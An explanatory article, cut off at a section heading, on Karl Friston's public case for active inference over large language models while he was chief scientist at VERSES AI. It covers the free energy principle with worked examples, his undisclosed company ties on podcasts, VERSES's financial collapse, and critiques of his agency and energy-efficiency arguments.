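# Karl Friston's public case for VERSES AI and active inference, 2022 to 2026

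## Who is Karl Friston, and where did Friston speak for VERSES?

Karl Friston is a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London (UCL) who originated the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things perceive and act. From December 2022 to June 2026 he was also chief scientist of VERSES AI, a small Canadian company that tried to build software based on that principle. In podcasts, at conferences and in company videos, he argued that active inference, the free energy principle applied to behaviour, was a better route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) than large language models (LLMs). AGI is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most mental tasks. LLMs are neural networks that learn to predict text and are the basis of systems such as GPT and Claude.

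VERSES gave up AI research in June 2026, but Friston's argument does not depend on the company. He had been explaining the science behind that argument in public before VERSES hired him.

### From brain imaging to VERSES

Friston became known for methods of analysing brain scans. The Fields Institute's *Distinguished Lecture Series* credits him with inventing statistical parametric mapping, which tests every point of a scan for activity that follows a task, and voxel-based morphometry, which compares the amount of tissue at each point between groups of people. He also invented dynamic causal modelling, a way to estimate how brain regions influence one another. Research on schizophrenia motivated much of this work. Friston became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2006 and holds a chair at UCL's Queen Square Institute of Neurology. His earlier work as a psychiatrist led him to the free energy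 principle, according to Big Biology's *The virus and the vegan* (2021), a podcast from fifteen months before he joined VERSES.

Gabriel René and Dan Mapes founded VERSES, which called itself a "cognitive computing company". VERSES's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists the company as incorporated in British Columbia, with executive offices in Los Angeles. Its main product, Genius, was a platform for software agents that make predictions and decisions under uncertainty. VERSES (2022) announced Friston's appointment as Chief Scientist on 1 December 2022. CDO Magazine's *Karl Friston joins VERSES as Chief Scientist* (2023) described the job as directing and overseeing the company's AI research and development. That same month, December 2022, Friston and VERSES colleagues published a white paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*,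 and VERSES said publicly that its platform was based on the paper's approach.

In VERSES's *Karl's Corner* (2025), a video series in which a company interviewer questions him, Friston gave two explanations of how the tie came about. The first is that he and the founders had independently reached the same vision, he through neuroscience and they through the "spatial web" (their plan for a shared network of people, places and machines). The second, which he called more banal, is that "all my students grew up and left me" and most of them went onto the VERSES payroll. On 23 December 2024 VERSES (2024) extended his exclusive contract and added performance-based incentives in recognition of his contributions to Genius, so from that date at the latest he stood to gain personally if the company's research went well.

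### The theory in outline

Friston likes to offer newcomers a low road and a high road into the theory, and he used both in *How Free Energy Shapes the Future of AI*, an episode of Singularity's podcast Feedback Loop.

The low road begins with perception. The brain receives only signals from the eyes, ears, skin and other organs, and has to work out what in the world caused them. On Friston's account, which he traces back through the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, the brain does this with a generative model, a model of how hidden causes produce observations. The model predicts what the senses should register if a given hypothesis about the world is right. The brain uses the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the actual signal, to correct the hypothesis, and then predicts again.

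The high road begins with physics. Anything that persists, such as a cell or a person, keeps returning to a limited range of states, so it mostly avoids sensations that would be surprising for a thing of its kind. The free energy principle is Friston's claim that one can describe any such thing as minimising surprise about what it senses.

Surprise here has an exact meaning. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation, so the less likely the observation, the larger the surprise. To compute it directly, a system would have to add up every possible cause of what it senses, which is hopeless for a model of any richness. Variational free energy is a stand-in that a system can compute, and it never falls below the true surprise. Friston credits the physicist Richard Feynman with this kind of free energy, and in StarTalk's *The Simulation Within with Karl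 Friston* he stressed that it is not the free energy of thermodynamics. It scores beliefs:

F = complexity − accuracy = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

In this formula, s stands for the hidden causes, o for the observation, p(s) for the belief before the observation, and q(s) for the belief after it. Complexity is the distance between those two beliefs, given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. Friston described it to Singularity as "how much you've changed your mind". Accuracy is how well the new belief accounts for the observation, on average.

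Suppose you are lying in bed and you give rain a 20% chance. Then you hear a patter on the window. Rain would make that sound 80% of the time, and on a dry night something else (a neighbour's sprinkler, say) would make it 10% of the time. Here is how three possible reactions score:

| Belief in rain after the patter | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.00 | −1.89 | 1.89 |
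| 67% | 0.51 | −0.92 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 1.61 | −0.22 | 1.83 |

Keeping the original belief adds no complexity but explains the sound badly, while becoming certain explains it well but requires a large change of belief. A belief of 67% scores best, and this is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives. At that point, free energy equals the true surprise. The overall chance of a patter under the model is 24%, so the surprise is −ln 0.24, or 1.43.

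You could also get up and look instead of just lying there listening. Active inference covers such choices with the same model. It gives each possible course of action a score, called expected free energy, that counts both the outcomes an agent prefers and the information it would gain. Walking to the window scores well on information, even though it doesn't change the weather. Friston's example on StarTalk was eye movement, since what people see depends on where they look. He bases his notion of agency on this. In Karl's Corner, he explained that being an agent means selecting among paths into the future, which a system can do only if its model includes the consequences of its own actions.

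One of StarTalk's hosts asked whether Friston's ideas were more than fancier words for what people already knew. Friston compared them to Hamilton's principle of least action, which physicists use to derive the motion of a football. He said such a principle is useful when someone applies it to build or simulate things, such as a robot or a digital twin of a patient with schizophrenia. That is a fair answer, but if the free energy principle is a recipe for writing models, then even if it is true, someone would still have to test software written to the recipe to find out whether it outperforms an LLM.

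### Company channels, paid stages and independent shows

VERSES ran some of the platforms on which Friston spoke. Karl's Corner is the clearest example, and its questions were friendly. In the August 2025 instalment, the interviewer asked what was "fundamentally wrong" with the approach of AI systems that fail, and how active inference gets right what traditional AI gets wrong. Another instalment followed in October. Earlier that year, VERSES (2025) had advertised a webinar for 13 February, "Intelligence in the Age of Agents", with Friston and René as speakers and the neuroscientist and investor Olivier Oullier as moderator. The first topic listed was the success of Genius at Atari games and the code-breaking game Mastermind.

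VERSES also sponsored events run by others at which Friston spoke or was scheduled to speak. *Davos 2025 Restrospective* (VERSES, 2025) states that the company was the main sponsor of the Centaurs AI Summit at Davos in January 2025. Friston gave a talk there on the efficiency limits of LLMs and joined the software developer Travis Oliphant for a fireside chat, which Oullier again moderated. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal also took part in the summit, so it was hardly a closed company event. The International Workshop on Active Inference, held in Montreal from 15 to 17 October 2025, is harder to classify because it is a scientific meeting with close ties to VERSES. The company was a sponsor (VERSES, 2025), one of its researchers had founded the workshop, and another was general chair that year. The programme listed a keynote by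 Friston and a public conversation between him and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of LLMs.

Listeners to the independent shows often did not know that the professor criticising LLMs also worked for a company with a rival product. Steven Parton, the host of Feedback Loop, introduced Friston as a professor of neuroscience at UCL, and VERSES never came up, although Friston mentioned colleagues in industry in passing. Singularity Radio's *How Free Energy Shapes the Future of AI* (2023) dates that conversation to 1 May 2023, five months after the appointment. In the interview, Friston said that from a physicist's point of view the race for more data and more parameters was "exactly the wrong direction". A listener could reasonably have taken this for the opinion of a disinterested academic.

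StarTalk's hosts likewise mentioned only Friston's UCL post. When one of them raised the white paper, Friston said that he had written it with colleagues in industry and named VERSES (rendered as "versus AI" in the transcript), but he did not say that he had a job there. The episode is undated but probably from 2024, because the hosts put the 1999 film *The Matrix* about 25 years in the past and Friston recalled talking with Marcus in Davos a few months earlier.

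Machine Learning Street Talk, a long-form technical podcast, had Friston on at least three times in these years. VERSES does not appear in the show notes to *Prof. KARL FRISTON 3.0* (2023), even though the three-hour episode was about the white paper, or in those to *Why Intelligence Can't Get Too Large (Goldilocks principle)* (2025). The host may still have mentioned the company in the recordings. The omission does not seem to be a policy, since the podcast's *The Physics of Survival* (2023) presents another guest, Maxwell Ramstead, as director of research at VERSES. Ramstead and a second VERSES employee, Christopher Buckley, joined Friston for the remaining episode, which the company later reposted as *Autopoietic Enactivism and the Free Energy Principle* (2024).

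Some shows disclosed more about Friston's connection to VERSES. Eye On A.I.'s *How the Free Energy Principle Could Rewrite AI* (2025) calls Friston an "advisor to Verses AI", which understates his post but does alert listeners to the connection, and the notes identify AXIOM, the game-learning system under discussion, as belonging to VERSES. On Hidden Layers, Ron Green interviewed Friston and Mapes in *Rewiring AI*; the description names Mapes as a founder of VERSES but gives no company post for Friston. Doorknob Comments, a psychiatry podcast, closed its interview with a segment on VERSES and linked to the company's site.

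| Date | Independent show | Sponsors in the notes | VERSES tie as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2023 | Machine Learning Street Talk | Numerai | Not in the notes |
| 1 May 2023 | Singularity (Feedback Loop) | None | None; UCL only |
| 5 September 2023 | Machine Learning Street Talk, reposted by VERSES | Not established | Chief scientist, in the company's repost |
| 2024 (inferred) | StarTalk | None | UCL from the hosts; Friston names VERSES as colleagues |
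| 10 September 2025 | Machine Learning Street Talk | Gemini CLI, Prolific, cyber•Fund | Not in the notes |
| 19 November 2025 | Eye On A.I. | AGNTCY | "Advisor" |
| Undated | *Rewiring AI* (Hidden Layers) | None | Stated for Mapes, not for Friston |
| Undated | Doorknob Comments | None | Closing segment and link |

VERSES is not listed as a sponsor of any of these shows, and not all of them count as promotion. Much of the Feedback Loop episode deals with brain scanners and evolution. The September 2025 conversation on Machine Learning Street Talk is largely about consciousness and whether a virus is intelligent. Friston gave the same account of the brain on Big Biology in 2021, when he had no job at VERSES. He did not hide his VERSES post, which is listed in his Fields Institute biography. The company did make use of the independent shows afterwards. Its October 2025 newsletter listed the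 Machine Learning Street Talk episode and a Financial Times feature on Friston and René under the heading "VERSES in the news".

Some outsiders judged Friston's theory separately from the company's claims. John Sowa, a computer scientist who had worked in research and development at IBM for thirty years, started a forum thread about Friston after VERSES took out a full-page New York Times advertisement for an open letter to OpenAI. In *More about Dr. Karl Firston, Chief Scientist at Verses AI*, Sowa (2023) liked the criticism of generative AI but declined to defend the company's claims until it produced software that supported them. Ricardo Sanz, who heads a laboratory for autonomous systems in Madrid, replied that Friston's work was "ok", good old classic mathematics, but that the VERSES narrative was "classic bullshit".

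### The end of AI work at VERSES

The software found few buyers. VERSES had revenue of $155,000 in the fiscal year to March 2025, down 92% from the year before, and lost $42.99 million, according to Equibles' *VRSSF · Verses AI Inc. · Financials*, a digest of the company's regulatory filings. VERSES's *Management's Discussion & Analysis* (2025) gives the same $155,000 for the three months to September 2024, so all of the year's revenue seems to have come in that quarter.

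Genius went on sale in April 2025, aimed at banks and asset managers. Sales then rose from a very low base. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports revenue of $818,632 and a net loss of $24.98 million for the nine months to December 2025, or about thirty dollars lost for every dollar of revenue. The last quarter was the best of the three, with revenue of $417,932 and a loss of $5.48 million, down from $16.81 million a year earlier. The loss shrank mostly because operating expenses fell by 58%.

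On 16 January 2026 VERSES (2026) announced further cuts that would reduce its headcount by about half, and some executives deferred their salaries. Both founders resigned on 10 February for what VERSES (2026) called personal reasons, and David T. Scott became interim chief executive. Scott later said that the company already faced "extreme liquidity constraints" when he arrived. He spent four months looking for new funding, a merger partner or a buyer for the assets, but could not close a deal.

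On 18 June 2026 VERSES (2026) announced the end of its AI research and development. The board cited the company's limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of product development and the time it would take to reach revenue. The last two reasons amount to an admission that, after three and a half years under Friston's scientific direction, the company's product Genius was still some way from paying for itself. None of the four is a judgement on active inference as a theory, since many start-ups run out of cash whether or not their science is sound.

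The same announcement reported Friston's resignation without giving a reason. The company said that its president, James Hendrickson, and chief technology officer, Hari Thiruvengada, also left because of disagreements with the board, including over unpaid wages. VERSES also ended its relationship with an unnamed global investment firm, although finance had been Genius's target market. A day later, the Cboe Canada exchange suspended trading in the shares and opened a 90-day review of the listing. Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026) records a closing price of 38 Canadian cents, which valued the company at about C$3.7 million.

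## What did Friston say about language models and AGI, and how did others answer?

Friston's main objection to LLMs is that they are not agents. He holds that a system that cannot choose what it observes lacks something essential to intelligence, and that more data will not make up for it. He grants that LLMs predict text well, and on StarTalk he called their fluency "very compelling".

### The argument from agency

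Put together from several interviews, the argument runs as follows:

1. An intelligent agent chooses what data it receives.
2. To choose well, it needs a model of what each of its actions would reveal.
3. An LLM makes no such choice, because developers hand it the training data and users hand it the prompts.
4. An LLM is therefore not an agent, and so it is not intelligent.

To support the first step, Friston told StarTalk that people ignore about 99% of what their senses deliver at any moment. He called this selection "a hallmark of truly intelligent behavior". One of the hosts remarked that a two-year-old who has learned what a ball is will recognise one anywhere, while an AI may struggle in a new setting. Friston agreed and said the difference comes from how each learns. A child has to move her eyes and body to find out how balls look in different places, so she builds a model that works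 in all of them. LLMs are "just given everything", and nothing forces them to build such a model.

He stated the third step most clearly in the August 2025 Karl's Corner from VERSES. He said LLMs can predict what will happen next, "but this is not under their control". To be an agent, he argued, an LLM would have to choose whom to listen to and "actually issue the prompts". On StarTalk he had also said the intelligence lies with the person who writes the prompts, because asking the right question is the hard part and producing the answer is "the easy bit".

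The fourth step, that if an LLM is not an agent "then it can't be intelligent", is the weakest, and Friston did not argue for it. Earlier in the same conversation, a host recalled a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which Einstein's brain survives in a jar and answers questions. Friston compared an LLM to such a brain with the knowledge of perhaps a million other people added, and said this was not the embodied intelligence he had been talking about. But most people would call a brain intelligent if it could still explain relativity, even if it could no longer choose what to look at. Friston could answer that Einstein built the model in that brain by acting on the world for decades. That would explain how Einstein became intelligent, but it would not rule out a machine becoming intelligent some other way.

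### Paying to look first

Expected free energy makes the first two steps exact. One common way to write it is:

G(π) = −E[ln p(o | C)] − E[D_KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))]

Here π is a course of action, C represents the agent's preferences, and the averages are over the observations the agent predicts if it follows π. The first term is large when the agent expects outcomes it does not want. The second subtracts the information it expects to gain, measured as the distance between its beliefs about hidden causes before and after the observation. The agent picks the course of action with the lowest total.

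In variational free energy, the same kind of distance was a penalty called complexity. The sign changes because the two formulas have different purposes. Someone interpreting a noise should not change their mind more than the noise warrants, but someone deciding what to do next has reason to seek observations that could change their mind.

In the earlier example, the patter on the window left you 67% sure of rain. You can stay in bed, or you can cross a cold floor and look outside. We can give crossing the floor a penalty of 0.4 on the same logarithmic scale, while staying in bed has no penalty and gives you no new information. Looking outside would settle whether it's raining, so the expected information gain equals your present uncertainty. If we treat 67% as exactly two thirds, that is −(⅔ ln ⅔ + ⅓ ln ⅓), or 0.64.

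| Option | Cost in comfort | Expected information | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in bed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Get up and look | 0.40 | 0.64 | −0.24 |
| Look a second time | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

So you make the effort to get up. You would learn nothing from a second look, so you go back to bed. If you had been 99% sure of rain to begin with, the expected gain would have been only 0.06, and you would have stayed in bed.

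An agent that counted only comfort would never check for rain. A planner that maximises reward might check if knowing about the rain could help it save washing on the line. Both this planner and an active inference agent can therefore seek information, but active inference values information whether or not the agent has a use for it.

### "Who cares how?"

The most direct challenge came from one of the StarTalk hosts, almost certainly the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson (the transcript has no speaker labels). He described a cartoon in which two captive dolphins doubt that the noises humans make at each other are communication, and suggested that people may be making the same mistake about LLMs. "Who cares how it generates what it is?" he asked. He argued that if an LLM gives you the result you wanted, refusing to call it intelligent could just be human ego.

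Friston conceded the point about ego. He then said that a bee, a termite and a police officer reading a room all move, "whereas the large language model doesn't". Tyson had asked about results, so this reply about means does not answer him on its own. It would do so only if systems that cannot gather their own data also produce worse results, for instance by failing in unfamiliar settings. Friston believed that they do, a claim that can be tested.

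The hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk discussed ChatGPT with Friston for about 17 minutes of a three-hour episode in March 2023. Video Highlight's *Karl Friston*, a machine-made summary, often leaves it unclear who is speaking, but they seem to have analysed ChatGPT together more than they argued about it. One speaker, probably a host, had found ChatGPT useful for code and emails and said such models had an emergent ability to reason from a prompt. The speakers also said that a generative AI produces more of the kind of material it learned from, whereas a navigation app forms beliefs about the traveller's situation, a contrast that fits Friston's argument. On this view, the interesting part of ChatGPT is the exchange in which a person selects from what it offers.

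In January 2024, Friston discussed the question for an hour on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Does AI Have Agency?* (2024) with Riddhi Pitliya, an Oxford doctoral student who, according to the show notes, worked with him at VERSES. The notes tie agency to all living systems that keep sensory surprise low, and especially to those that appear to plan many steps ahead. On the show again in September 2025, Friston reserved a "strange" kind of agency for creatures that can model themselves and think about the future. A bacterium meets the notes' broad threshold but not the one Friston set in 2025, so "LLMs are not agents" means little unless the threshold is specified. Friston's case against LLMs used the definition in Karl's Corner, choosing among actions by modelling their consequences, which falls somewhere between the two.

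### LeCun, Summerfield and Kulveit

In January 2024 Friston appeared on a panel at Davos with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, including LLMs). HackerNoon's *Deep Learning is Rubbish*, a teaser for an article by Denise Holt, reports that Friston proclaimed that deep learning is rubbish and that LeCun replied, "The future of AI is non-generative." VERSES (2024) confirmed the debate and listed themes such as natural versus artificial intelligence, but quoted neither man.

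Both quotations therefore rest on Holt, who is not a neutral source. The author box in *Exclusive Interview* (Holt, 2023) describes Holt as a founder and keynote speaker who specialises in active inference. Holt had no obvious reason to make Friston sound crude, though a blunt quotation makes a better headline. A post on VERSES's LinkedIn page linked to a video of the discussion, which would settle the wording.

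If Holt quoted LeCun correctly, LeCun agreed with Friston that LLMs were not enough but disagreed about what should replace them. LeCun has argued for years that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. By "non-generative" he means systems that predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word, whereas active inference starts from a generative model.

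Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford who also works at Google DeepMind, replied more directly in a debate held by the British Neuroscience Association, probably in 2026, and the audience voted for his side. The Agora Collective's *What is Fundamental Intelligence?* quotes his opening joke: for 19 of the 20 years that Friston had called the brain a generative model, people found this eccentric, "and then large language models happened". Summerfield thinks LLMs are incomplete, whereas Friston thinks they are wrong in principle. Self-attention, which an LLM uses to find the relevant parts of a text, works like a memory searched by content, and Summerfield sees a resemblance to how the brain combines general knowledge with memories of particular events. He thinks LLMs lack a body, richer memory and the active search for information, and he would add these to existing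 systems.

Summerfield also pointed out that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had produced AlphaGo (the program that beat the world's best Go players) and today's AI agents. In The Agora Collective's paraphrase, Friston accepted that this was perhaps enough for engineering, but not for understanding intelligence. If the paraphrase is accurate, this was a large concession, because building AGI is an engineering goal, and a theory of intelligence could be correct without being the quickest way to build AGI.

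Some researchers accept Friston's theory but reject his conclusion. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Kulveit discussed "Predictive Minds", a paper he had co-written, whose subtitle calls LLMs "atypical active inference agents". "Predictive Minds" argued that LLMs fit the framework except that they lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the effects. It also gave reasons to think that developers would soon close that loop. Friston described the same gap, but Kulveit treated it as something developers could fix.

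### The letter to OpenAI

VERSES's management was much bolder about AGI than Friston, its chief scientist. On 19 December 2023, VERSES ran *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* as a full-page advertisement in the New York Times. Only Gabriel René, then chief executive, signed it, although he named Friston as the leader of the research.

René began with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that reaching AGI would take "another breakthrough". He cited OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. "We believe VERSES qualifies for your assistance," he wrote. He based this on what he called a "significant internal breakthrough" on the tractability problem of probabilistic AI, the difficulty of computing beliefs when a model allows for many possible causes.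 René said the resulting agents matched and often surpassed the best deep learning.

René gave no benchmark score and cited no paper describing the advance. In a news report from the same day, *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*, Wright (2023) noted the shortage of technical detail. René also wrote that VERSES was "still in the early stages", which is hard to reconcile with a charter clause for projects close to AGI. In the forum thread he started a week later, Sowa reasoned that no company would buy such an advertisement without at least a prototype, but noticed that none of the publications on Friston's list described an implementation.

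Friston was warier of the term "AGI". He told StarTalk that people had told him off for using the acronym "because it's so ill-defined", and that those who speak of general AI or superintelligence "just mean natural intelligence". But in the August 2025 interview with VERSES, he contrasted LLMs with the "generalized artificial intelligence that we aspire to".

Equating general intelligence with natural intelligence also has critics. Ricardo Sanz, the engineer who mocked VERSES's narrative in Sowa's thread, listed "the intelligence=brain fallacy" among the biggest obstacles to AGI. A StarTalk host asked why anyone should copy a brain full of evolutionary baggage. Friston replied that the free energy principle does not prescribe the best form for an intelligent thing, only how a thing with given preferred states will behave. That is a reasonable defence of the principle, but it weakens the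 case against LLMs. A principle that prescribes no particular form gives no reason in advance to exclude a transformer, the kind of network behind most LLMs.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that comes close to testing what Friston claimed. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based environments without instructions. An agent has to explore, work out the goal, model how the environment responds and then plan. The tasks avoid language and outside knowledge, so an LLM cannot rely on what it has read. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the games reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear".

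In August 2025 Friston told VERSES that he had been intrigued by talks with the engineer behind the ARC challenge. The transcript garbles the engineer's name, but it must be François Chollet. Friston said they both expected the next big step to come from more deliberate, more biological forms of reasoning, so he can hardly call the test hostile.

At first the results fit Friston's argument well. Chollet reported that human testers could solve every environment, while frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026.

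That was no longer true eight months later. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted ARC Prize's verified results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, he gave 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The standard figures are the better guide to what the models can do by themselves, because engineers may have done part of the work in an adapted setup. According to the notes to an episode of Machine Learning Street Talk, the score measures how efficiently an agent uses its actions, not simply the share of games it solves, so a system that reaches the solution only through long trial and error earns little.

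VERSES does not appear to have published its own score on ARC-AGI-3. Its *Active Inference Research* features AXIOM's results on the Gameworld 10k arcade games and a robotics result on Meta's Habitat benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 would have been a natural next test for AXIOM, but it came out after VERSES had halved its staff and three months before the company gave up research. The missing score is therefore no evidence that AXIOM would have failed.

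### Are LLM agents now agents in Friston's sense?

Friston was right about an LLM that answers a single question, which has no influence over what it reads. But in the leading systems of 2026, a program runs the LLM in a loop, lets it press a key, search the web or execute code, and feeds back the result, so what the model reads next depends on what it has just done. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train these models on their own attempts at tasks, so "just given everything" describes only the first stage of their training.

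Such agents appear to meet the definition of an agent in Karl's Corner. They choose among actions, and their actions determine what data they receive. On ARC-AGI-3 they do this in environments whose rules they haven't been told, and an agent that could not anticipate what an action will reveal would waste too many actions to score well. They also issue prompts when they write search queries, ask users questions and give instructions to other copies of the model.

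Friston's best reply is that his definition concerns how a system chooses, and a score measures only how well it performs. An LLM agent may have learned habits of exploration from text and rewarded practice without taking its uncertainty into account. The hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk raised a similar doubt when they discussed with guests from Tufa Labs, a small research lab that sponsors the show, whether transformers plan at all or "just fake it well enough". Friston could add that someone else gave the agent its task.

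The point about tasks is weak, since an employee who takes on an assignment does not stop being an agent. The point about mechanism is better, but Friston does not hold other creatures to that standard. He told StarTalk that a bee has plans, and he can only have inferred this from what bees do. The standard would also undermine his answer to Tyson, because if a machine can master unfamiliar environments without being an agent in this strict sense, such agency is not necessary for mastering them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers takes a middle position and calls LLMs "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Friston could accept that label, but he would then have to say which abilities quasi-agents lack.

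Friston has not softened his view so far. In July 2026, a month after he left VERSES, he and Ayush Prakash wrote in The Montréal Review that active inference is something AI like Claude or ChatGPT "will never do" (Prakash and Friston, 2026, *The Infinity of the Brain and the Void of the Machine*). Both men's biographies disclose a stake in alternatives to LLMs. Prakash is chief of staff at New Sapience, which sells "deterministic" AI, and Friston is listed as chief scientist of Stanhope AI, another start-up that works with active inference.

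Prakash and Friston are partly right. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it does not carry a lesson from one user to the next unless its developers retrain it or add a memory. But Prakash and Friston also wrote that the world models of these systems never update, and even that the systems have no world models. If that were true, an LLM agent could not do well on ARC-AGI-3, because it could not discover the rules of a new game without revising anything as it played.

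They allowed that a curious AI is possible in principle, if developers replace reinforcement learning with active inference. It would need to choose among futures by their consequences, keep track of its own uncertainty and value the chance to reduce it. They wrote that people will know it has arrived "when your AI starts prompting you". Coding agents already ask users questions when a request is unclear, though Friston could say that they ask to finish the job and not because they are curious.

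## Would active inference need less energy and data?

On Singularity, Friston objected to the race for more data and parameters. He said a good system should instead look for "the least data, the smart data, the sparse data" that will resolve its uncertainty, and should run efficiently on local devices. On StarTalk, he said AI should be "the size of a bee" and pointed out that our brains work on "20 watts, not 20 kilowatts".

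Some of this is engineering advice, which people can test by building systems that follow it. But Friston also argued that the savings follow from physics, and that argument is much weaker.

### The price of changing your mind

The physical argument starts from complexity, the part of variational free energy that measures how much a belief changes. To change a belief, a brain or computer has to overwrite whatever stored the old one. Under Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing a bit releases at least a minimum amount of heat. A system that explains its data with smaller changes of belief therefore has a lower minimum energy requirement. Friston told Singularity that changing your mind "literally" takes joules.

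That is true, but the cost is tiny. At room temperature (300 kelvin) the minimum is:

E = k_B T ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

In the earlier example, going from 20% to 67% sure of rain had a complexity of 0.51 in natural-log units, or 0.74 bits, so the minimum heat is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Even if every operation erased a full 16-bit number, the heat required by Landauer's principle would be about one part in 15 million of the total. Newer chips use less energy per operation, but nowhere near millions of times less. Almost all the power goes to things the principle does not cover, such as moving numbers between memory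 and processor. If active inference eliminated all the heat the principle requires, the electricity bill would not noticeably change.

Brains are also far from the limit. As a crude estimate, if 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on one signal a second, the brain's 20 watts comes to 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, tens of millions of times the minimum.

Another gap in the argument is that complexity measures how far a belief has moved, not how much work it took to find the new belief. A computer could reach 67% by applying Bayes' rule once, or by simulating a million wet and dry nights. The complexity would be the same, but the simulation would use far more electricity.

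### Two kinds of free energy

Friston told StarTalk that the free energy in his theory is not thermodynamic free energy. But he told Singularity that a system that minimises it will also work in "the most energy efficient way", and that at this level of mathematics there is "no real distinction" between energy and information.

On the most charitable reading, variational and thermodynamic free energy are different but linked. Thermodynamic free energy concerns heat and work, but a system has to store its beliefs physically, so complexity, which measures how much those beliefs change to fit the data, sets a minimum on the energy it uses. If two systems explain the same data equally well, the one that changes its beliefs less has the lower minimum.

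Even so, "most energy efficient" is an overstatement, because minimising free energy also rewards accuracy. In the rain example, it favours using energy to form a more accurate belief over ignoring the patter.

He also told StarTalk that intelligent behaviour follows a path of least action, and that this makes it the most efficient in electricity and carbon footprint as well as in information. In physics, the principle of least action identifies the path a system actually takes. It applies equally to the particles in a wasteful data centre and those in a brain, so it can't be used to determine which uses less power. In Friston's version, the action is free energy added up over time, which again evaluates beliefs rather than measuring energy use.

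Active inference could still save energy and data in practice. A simpler model has fewer parameters to store and update, and an agent may need less data if it chooses informative observations. The savings could be large, but they depend on the algorithm and the hardware, so someone has to measure them.

### Is the brain the right yardstick?

The 20-watt brain proves that general intelligence can run on very little power, but not that active inference is the reason. A brain stores and processes information in the same place, whereas a conventional chip spends much of its energy fetching numbers from memory. The white paper that Friston discussed on StarTalk also recommended brain-like (neuromorphic) hardware and computing with light, either of which might save power for neural networks too.

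A fair comparison also has to include time, because watts measure the rate of energy use. Over an eight-hour working day, a brain uses 160 watt-hours. An H100 at full power uses that much in about 14 minutes. Which uses less energy for a given job depends on how long the job takes, how many chips it needs and how many users share them.

Training is harder to compare. Friston told StarTalk that evolution tests models of the world, so creatures end up "inheriting inferences". A toddler who learns what a ball is from one example is therefore relying on hundreds of millions of years of earlier trials. Counting an LLM's training data but not the toddler's evolution understates how much data her learning depends on.

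On StarTalk, a host, probably Tyson, asked Friston about the brain's evolutionary baggage. Friston answered that his principle prescribes no best form. This doesn't support the energy argument, because it leaves the brain as just one design among many. The host had just said that astronomers use neural networks to pick out interesting galaxies. He no longer thinks the brain works that way, but he said, "It's still helpful to us."

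Friston himself gave a reason to doubt that AI can be as small as a bee. He asked on Singularity why creatures become more sophisticated if free energy favours simple models. He answered that they live among other complicated creatures and need increasingly complex models to keep up with them. An AI that works with people would have the same problem.

### Mastermind and Atari

VERSES first tried to demonstrate its efficiency with games, including Mastermind, in which one player hides a row of coloured pegs and the other tries to deduce it from feedback on each guess. In a headline in its *Featured Content*, VERSES reports that Genius outperformed DeepSeek R1, a Chinese LLM trained to reason step by step.

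Mastermind suits active inference because a good guess reveals a lot about the code. But in 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published an algorithm that solves the standard game, with four pegs and six colours, in at most five guesses. It lists all 1,296 possible codes, crosses out those that the feedback rules out, and chooses the guess that leaves the shortest list in the worst case. A laptop can run it at almost no cost. Beating an LLM at Mastermind therefore only confirms that a specialised program can be better and cheaper at a narrow puzzle.

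The Atari tests were harder because the agent had to learn from the screen. The widely used Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 steps of play in each of 26 games. VERSES made a variant with a tenth of the data, as Baystreet.ca's *This Breakthrough AI Data Could be an Industry Game-Changer* explains. According to VERSES's *Mastering Atari Games with Natural Intelligence*, an agent powered by Genius trained for two hours, matched or beat top-ranking models that had ten times the data, and played several perfect games of Pong.

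The Deep Dive's *Verses AI Genius Platform Outperforms Leading Algorithms In Atari 10K Challenge* names three games, Pong, Boxing and Freeway, and one rival, IRIS, a transformer-based agent from 2022. It mistakenly presents the difference between Genius's 350,000 parameters and IRIS's 8 million as "96% less compute". A small model can still use a lot of computing power if it simulates hundreds of possible futures before every move.

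### How AXIOM learns a game

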